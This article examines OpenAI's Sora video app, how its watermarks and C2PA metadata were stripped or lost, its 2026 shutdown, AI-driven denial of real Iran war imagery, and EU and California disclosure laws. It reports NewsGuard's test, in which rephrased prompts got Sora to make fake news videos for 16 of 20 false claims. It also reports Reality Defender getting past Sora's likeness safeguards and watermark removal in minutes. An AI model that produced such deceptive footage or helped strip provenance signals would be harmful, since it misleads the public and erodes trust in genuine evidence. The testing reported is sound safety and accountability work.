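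This argument has some merit, since Google already had a comparable generator and holding back Sora would not have kept realistic AI video away from the public. Notopoulos thought that people who tried the app would get better at identifying its videos, and the forensics expert Hany Farid agreed that trying it was good advice. But people can learn that any video might be fake without learning how to tell which ones are. Gregory told Dunn there was "a big difference" between working out how to judge video in a more complex world and never believing any of it. If the public learns only to disbelieve video, the liar's dividend grows.

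### NewsGuard's test

On 14 October two NewsGuard analysts gave Sora 20 false claims that had recently spread online. They left out claims about named public officials because Sora's rules prohibited videos of public figures. When Sora refused a prompt, they rephrased it up to twice. Rubinson and Chomnalez reported that Sora produced videos for 16 of the 20 claims, 11 at the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims that came from Russian influence operations.

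Most of the results looked like news broadcasts. One showed immigration officers detaining a toddler and was more convincing than the blurry picture that originally accompanied the claim. Sora refused to make four videos, including one about a supposed link between vaccines and cancer, but NewsGuard could not tell why it had refused some claims and accepted others.

The 80% figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 20 prompts. It measures how often Sora complied with attempts to mislead, not how many users made such attempts or how many viewers would have believed the results. Still, the test covered the area that OpenAI's published results had left out. OpenAI told NewsGuard that its policies prohibit misleading people through impersonation, scams or fraud, but its filters did not reliably enforce that rule for fake news reports.

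The restrictions on real people worked somewhat better when NewsGuard tested them. A prompt that described Ukraine's president indirectly got past them on 10 October but failed on 15 and 16 October, and similar attempts with Donald Trump and Elon Musk also failed. A more determined effort by researchers at the detection company Reality Defender got past the likeness safeguards for every well-known person they tried, TIME reported.

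### What happens to the signals when a clip leaves Sora

A clip made in the Sora app was supposed to come with a visible watermark and C2PA metadata, and OpenAI's staff could also search for it with internal tools. But according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), subscribers to the most expensive plan could download some videos without the visible watermark, and the version of Sora for software developers added neither the watermark nor the metadata.

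Tests of the metadata on downloaded clips gave mixed results. The Post found it in the clip it generated. But one user who tested downloads from Sora's website found it only in files without the visible watermark, which most users could not download. In early 2026, The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* reported that clips had the metadata when saved with Sora's download button but not when saved another way. Gregory had told Dunn that Sora embedded the metadata "very consistently", which was too generous if these results were typical.

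People could remove the visible watermark before reposting a clip. NewsGuard's analysts did so with a free online tool in about four minutes, leaving a slight blur. Indicator posted a fake fire video without its watermark to Instagram, LinkedIn and YouTube, and none of the three platforms labelled it.

The metadata usually disappeared when a video was uploaded. The Post uploaded its clip to eight social platforms with their default settings, and all of them stripped the metadata. Only YouTube disclosed that the clip was not authentic, in a description that viewers had to open. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn, sit on the steering committee of the coalition behind the C2PA standard.

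A larger audit suggests that the Post's clip was not unusual. Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on five platforms over three weeks, and the platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, about a third. Pinterest did best, at 55%. TikTok labelled videos from its own AI tool but no others. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead the C2PA effort, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

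If someone then saves the clip from one platform and reposts it on another, the copy may have no visible watermark and no metadata. OpenAI might still be able to trace it, but a journalist would have to ask OpenAI or use detection tools. An ordinary viewer might ask a chatbot, which is unlikely to help. In a NewsGuard test that The Decoder described, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of Sora videos without visible watermarks, and Google's Gemini, the best of the three chatbots tested, missed 78%.

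These tests support Gregory's judgement that Sora's watermarks were easy to remove and that its metadata was usually lost between platforms. They also support his older argument that responsibility has to extend along the whole pipeline, since even perfect metadata from OpenAI would not have survived those uploads. OpenAI came to accept part of this, explaining in *Advancing content provenance* that it was adding Google's invisible watermark, SynthID, to "preserve a signal when metadata does not survive". But it had also weakened its promise about visible watermarks, which appeared on "many outputs" rather than all of them in the March 2026 version of its safety statement, *Creating with Sora safely*.

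Even if the signals stayed intact, some viewers could still be fooled. NewsGuard found three Sora videos that appeared to show police detaining and pepper-spraying left-wing protesters. They drew millions of views with the watermark still visible, and many users seemed to believe them. Gregory's essay includes a similar case, in which people believed an invented protester's confession to violence despite its AI labels. However, the Post cited research by Arosha Bandara and Dilrukshi Gamage that found labels effective at informing people that content was fake. Labels can help viewers who notice and understand them, but Sora's watermark was a small moving "Sora" that viewers could miss or misunderstand.

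### Public Citizen demands withdrawal

In a letter to Altman titled *Urgent Demand to Remove the Sora 2 AI Video Tool*, the American consumer group Public Citizen called for an "immediate, indefinite suspension" of public access to Sora 2 while OpenAI worked out firm limits with legal experts, civil rights organisations and democracy advocates. Fortune (2025) reported the letter on 11 November.

J.B. Branch, who wrote the letter, shared many of Gregory's concerns, citing the NewsGuard results, the fetish videos of women who had recorded cameos, and the threat to "visual truth" before the 2026 US midterm elections. Branch told Fortune that OpenAI's agreements with King's estate and the actor Bryan Cranston were "all well and good if you're famous". Gregory had likewise argued that safeguards for prominent people leave everyone else exposed.

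Branch and Gregory disagreed about the remedy. Branch called the provenance controls "useless" because people could remove the watermarks so easily. Gregory thought it was "great" that OpenAI included C2PA metadata, and wanted it to work everywhere. He did not ask for Sora's withdrawal in the essay, the podcast or the six points.

WITNESS's history helps explain his choice. Around 2010 it worked with the Guardian Project, a group of mobile security developers, on ObscuraCam, a phone app that blurred faces. WITNESS also used the app as a model to persuade YouTube and other companies to offer blurring themselves, because specialist tools rarely reached the people who most needed them. Gregory saw the same approach starting to work for provenance. In summer 2025 Google launched a phone that could prove a photo was authentic without compromising the user's privacy. He took this as validation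 of what WITNESS had argued for within the C2PA coalition.

Withdrawing Sora would have been faster, since OpenAI could do it alone, but Veo and other generators would have remained. Gregory's plan could cover all of them, but it needed cooperation from companies that had been promising labels for years. He had little faith in their goodwill and told Dunn that "we don't have the time" to depend on it, so he looked to regulation and consumer pressure to force them to act.

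## Sora's closure and the fate of Gregory's demands (2026)

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it would shut Sora down, less than six months after launching the app. The website and app closed on 26 April. OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* lists 24 September as the scheduled end date for the API, which let developers build Sora into their own software.

OpenAI said it wanted to focus its efforts as demand for computing power grew. The Sora team would continue its research on simulating the physical world, which OpenAI hoped to use in robotics. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* reported that Sora used a great deal of computing power when all the leading AI companies were short of it, and that downloads had fallen 45% by January. Disney's agreement to license more than 200 characters for AI video and invest $1 billion in OpenAI ended before any money changed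 hands.

Gregory told The Verge that he was not sorry to lose a tool for making "AI slop". But he was angry that things seemed to change only for business reasons and not because of real harm (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator, civil society critiques lack of redress*). He accused OpenAI of spending six months normalising a world in which people are unsure what they are seeing, whether casual comedy or "conflict footage from Iran". He said the consequences "will reverberate even if the app is gone".

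OpenAI's account supports Gregory's complaint about motives. None of its stated reasons concerned misuse, and a day before the announcement it had promised stronger guardrails and stricter protections for videos featuring children and teenagers. His claim about lasting consequences is harder to test, because it is difficult to separate Sora's effect from that of its competitors. Google's Veo 3 had offered realistic scenes with sound four months before the Sora app appeared, and people were already passing off AI video as war footage in June 2025. Still, Sora probably made such videos familiar to many more people.

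The closure may also make old Sora clips harder to identify. OpenAI said it would permanently delete users' Sora data after any final export period. It did not explain what would happen to the internal tools its staff use to trace clips back to Sora. If those tools depend on the deleted data, nobody may be able to confirm the origin of a clip that has lost its watermark and metadata.

### The generators that remained

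Public Citizen had demanded Sora's withdrawal in November 2025, and four months later OpenAI announced its closure for unrelated reasons. Competitors immediately promoted or expanded their own video generators. The day after the announcement, Elon Musk said that xAI was "doubling down" on Grok Imagine, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI ‘Doubling Down’ on AI Videos After OpenAI Nixes Sora* (2026). According to *ByteDance Bids for Video Leadership*, ByteDance added its Seedance 2.0 model to the video-editing app CapCut for paying users in the United States, Japan, Latin America, Africa and elsewhere.

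In the comments Field quoted, Gregory criticised OpenAI and did not assess these competitors. But their expansion supports the objection that withdrawing Sora would leave other generators available.

### Real evidence denied in the Iran war

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 severely tested Gregory's warnings. That day, US strikes hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in the southern city of Minab. Iranian authorities reported about 170 deaths, including at least 110 schoolchildren. Days later, Iran's foreign minister posted a photograph of rows of small, freshly dug graves. *Generative AI and Atrocity Denial in War* (Alimardani and Rigot, 2026) reports that some opposition accounts in the Iranian diaspora immediately called the photograph AI-generated, but that later checks confirmed it was authentic.

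Mahsa Alimardani, Gregory's colleague at WITNESS, said in the Reuters Institute's *Trolling, memes and deepfakes* that people dismissed verified images of the casualties because the lighting was "too good" or a scene looked like a performance. "No forensic methodology, just vibes," she said. AI-generated images of the victims were also circulating, which made these dismissals more plausible.

Alimardani and Rigot recall that Gregory warned in 2021 that authoritarian governments could use the existence of deepfakes to dismiss genuine phone footage of their violence. In the Minab case, an authoritarian government instead published the authentic evidence, and some of its opponents rejected it. Gregory was right that people would use AI as an excuse to deny real atrocities, but governments are not the only ones who do it.

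A single fake can also discredit evidence against the Iranian state. In January 2026 Iranian security forces killed thousands of protesters. In April a pro-Israel commentator posted an AI-generated image of blood-soaked streets in Tehran and presented it as showing those killings. Fact-checkers exposed the fake, but Alimardani and Rigot argue that it still helped the government, which could point to it when dismissing genuine records. They give no example of an official using this image that way, so this part of their argument is a reasonable inference.

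Some accusers went beyond how an image looked and offered what looked like forensic analysis. The photojournalist Erfan Kouchari took pictures after a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran on 1 March. An X user called them AI-generated, citing apparently fabricated "heatmaps" that Alimardani and anlen later examined for Tech Policy Press. Kouchari published his original photographs beside the edited versions, which showed the same people in the same positions. A second photographer had photographed the scene seconds later from another angle. Kouchari wrote that he did not expect even the raw photographs to persuade his accusers.

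In another case, an account that called itself a research institute said in a thread that a New York Times photograph of a Tehran crowd was fabricated. It had analysed a screenshot of an Instagram post, including the surrounding buttons and text, instead of the original file. Compression in a screenshot can produce odd patterns whether or not the photograph is real. The thread drew more than 600,000 views.

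Gregory had argued for years that provenance would help people prove that footage is real. Alimardani judged that in the Iran war "provenance isn't yet a factor". She explained that most phones do not sign the images they take, most AI models do not embed provenance, and most platforms do not show it to users. Castellanos and Santos, also of WITNESS, wrote in November 2026 that most content still carried no provenance data.

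Better provenance might have helped Kouchari, because signed metadata could have travelled with his pictures and reached people who never saw his reply, if the platforms had preserved it. But it would have offered much the same proof as the originals he published, which did not convince people who distrusted anything from a state-affiliated news agency. Gregory had similarly said that the Rodney King video needed a public ready to believe it.

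Specialists could still establish what had happened. Sam Dubberley, who leads technology investigations at Human Rights Watch, told the Reuters Institute that fakes slowed the group's work but did not affect its findings. Investigators preserving evidence for future trials must now show that an image is not synthetic, as well as where and when it was taken. Alimardani said her team had received more requests for forensic examination than ever before, though she gave no figure. The damage in these cases was mostly to public belief in the days before specialists finished their checks.

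### Where the laws stand in December 2026

In his autumn 2025 essay on Sora, Gregory wanted lawmakers in the European Union and California to require transparency. Both now have such laws, but some of the most relevant duties have not yet taken effect.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets transparency duties for providers, which develop AI systems, and deployers, which use them. The Digital Omnibus, a 2026 law that amended the Act, delayed only one of these duties, giving providers with systems already on the market four more months to start marking their output. The EU explained in the law's text that these providers needed time to adapt. SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* confirms that the other duties kept their original date.

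In October 2025, California passed AB 853, which postponed the state's AI Transparency Act from January to August 2026 and extended it to online platforms and camera makers. The table lists the main duties under both laws, with California's as enacted in 2025.

| Law | Who must act | What they must do | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50 | Providers of generators new to the EU market since 2 August 2026 | Mark output so that software can recognise it as AI-generated | 2 August 2026 |
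| EU, Article 50 | Providers of generators already on the EU market before that date | The same | 2 December 2026 |
| EU, Article 50 | Deployers who publish deepfakes | Disclose that the content is artificial | 2 August 2026 |
| California | Providers of generators with more than a million monthly users | Embed a hidden disclosure, offer a visible one, and provide a free detection tool | 2 August 2026 |
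| California | Large online platforms | Show users available provenance data and avoid knowingly stripping it | 1 January 2027 |
| California | Makers of new cameras, phones and other recording devices | Let users include provenance data in what they record | 1 January 2028 |

Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026) sets out the two EU dates for marking. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), a provider that breaks the rule can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for smaller companies.

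The marking rule came too late for Sora. The app had closed in April, and the API was due to end more than two months before the December deadline for existing generators. The API was the version that added neither a visible watermark nor C2PA metadata when The Washington Post examined it in 2025.

A voluntary Code of Practice gives companies one way to comply with Article 50. Companies that sign it agree to mark content in more than one way, for example with signed metadata and an invisible watermark. They also agree to offer free detection tools and do their best to preserve existing metadata. WITNESS, which helped to draft the Code, called it real progress. Its main objection was that the Code requires only a flag identifying content as AI-made, while a fuller record of where the content came from and what changed is optional.

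That leaves out much of the "recipe" Gregory wanted to show people. WITNESS wants the next version of the Code to make provenance compulsory while protecting privacy. This goes further than Gregory did in 2023, when he accepted compulsory disclosure of AI generation only in very specific cases. WITNESS kept his concern for people who have good reasons not to identify themselves, and wrote of a "right to remain unverified".

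Gregory's colleagues found other gaps. The Code encourages developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, to mark their output but does not require it. The EU's guidelines also exempt people who make deepfakes for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duty to disclose them. *EU AI Act Transparency Rules Are Now In Effect* (Santos and Castellanos, 2026) describes this as the most consequential exemption because it covers privately made deepfakes that go viral. According to the same guidelines, no watermarking and detection system works across all providers, so a journalist with a clip of unknown origin may have to try one company's detection tool after another.

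Article 50 also places its duties on providers and deployers, so it does little about platforms that remove metadata when users upload a file. California's law covers those platforms directly. If it works as written, they could no longer knowingly strip the metadata from a Sora-style clip, as all eight platforms did in the Post's 2025 test, and they would have to tell viewers about the provenance data they found. The law also comes close to Gregory's principle of revealing how a file was made and not who made it, because it separates data about the generating system from data about its user and bars the free detection tools from displaying personal data.

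Another of Gregory's requests, a targeted law against synthetic sexual images made without consent, has advanced further in Europe. Since 2 December 2026 the EU has banned AI systems that produce realistic sexual images, video or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The ban covers providers whose systems exist for that purpose, and those that could have foreseen such use and did not take reasonable precautions. It protects people in ways a label would not, since a label does little for the person in the image. Jarovsky gives the maximum fine as €35 million or 7% of turnover.

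Masnick objected to compulsory marking in *The EU Wanted A Deepfake Detector*, published in August 2026, arguing that the AI Act addresses a threat that "never really materialized" while burdening people who use the tools properly. He was writing about Anthropic's watermarking of text, which affects people who use AI to help them write, including non-native English speakers. His objection is weaker for videos of invented news events, because viewers have more reason to want to know that AI made them. But it applies to any label that treats a small AI edit the same as a complete fabrication, which was also why Gregory preferred a recipe.

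### Disputed evidence in court

US judges are considering a new rule for evidence that may be AI-generated. At present, under Federal Rule of Evidence 901, someone who offers a recording in court needs only enough supporting evidence for a jury to be able to find it genuine. A proposed Rule 901(c), in the draft that the judiciary's advisory committee discussed in 2025, would add two steps:

1. The party that calls a recording an AI fabrication must present enough evidence to support that finding.
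2. If it does, the party offering the recording must show that it is more likely than not authentic.

OpenAI and Meta warned judges that deepfakes could cause problems for the courts, and OpenAI said courts may have no reliable way to recognise them. But only 15 of 931 judges surveyed (1.6%) had faced a challenge involving deepfake evidence, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI Warns Courts May Have No Reliable Way to Spot AI Deepfake* (2026).

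The first step would limit the liar's dividend, because a lawyer could not challenge a video just by saying it looked artificial. The remarks about lighting in the Minab photographs would probably not be enough. The second step could hurt people with genuine evidence, especially if a judge accepted a detector's false alarm as grounds for an inquiry. A witness might have only a compressed copy of a video without metadata, and no money for an expert. Castellanos and Santos warned against any framework that would demand more proof from people who already struggle to provide it, though they were not discussing this rule.

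The survey provides little evidence that such disputes are already overwhelming US courts. It does not show how many fakes went unnoticed or how many of the challenges were false. It also covers court cases, where witnesses testify under oath and lawyers can question them, so it cannot show how often people reject real footage online.

### How much AI fakery causes harm?

AI-generated false content now makes up nearly a quarter of everything checked by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, according to its *What's the harm?* (2026), published in October. Fact-checkers choose which claims to check and probably favour prominent or worrying ones, so this figure is weak evidence of how much of all online content is AI-generated.

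Full Fact also worked with the University of Westminster to study 112 pieces of AI-generated or AI-altered misinformation that people in the UK saw tens of millions of times between January 2025 and March 2026. The sample included videos, fabricated audio, manipulated images and false statements from chatbots. The researchers used a model, developed over four years, to assess whether false claims could lead to specific consequences such as violence, financial loss or damage to health.

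Full Fact's *AI-Generated Misinformation in the UK* reports that 46 of the 112 items (41.1%) had substantive potential to cause or contribute to at least one such consequence. The other 66 (58.9%) had little or none. Most of the possible consequences involved a large part of society, for example through unrest or changes in political attitudes, rather than one individual or group.

These results fit Gregory's view that much AI content is harmless and that a smaller part deserves serious attention. The researchers rated each item's potential for harm, not how much harm it caused. Full Fact describes the sample as a snapshot, so the 41% figure does not apply to AI misinformation in general.

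The researchers separately judged that 94 items (83.9%) were substantively misleading and gave the public further reason to distrust information. This finding is closer to Gregory's concern about a gradual loss of trust, but the researchers based it on the content and did not survey people who saw it. The study also covers only false material, so it would leave out the real photograph of the Minab graves and the harm done by calling it fake.
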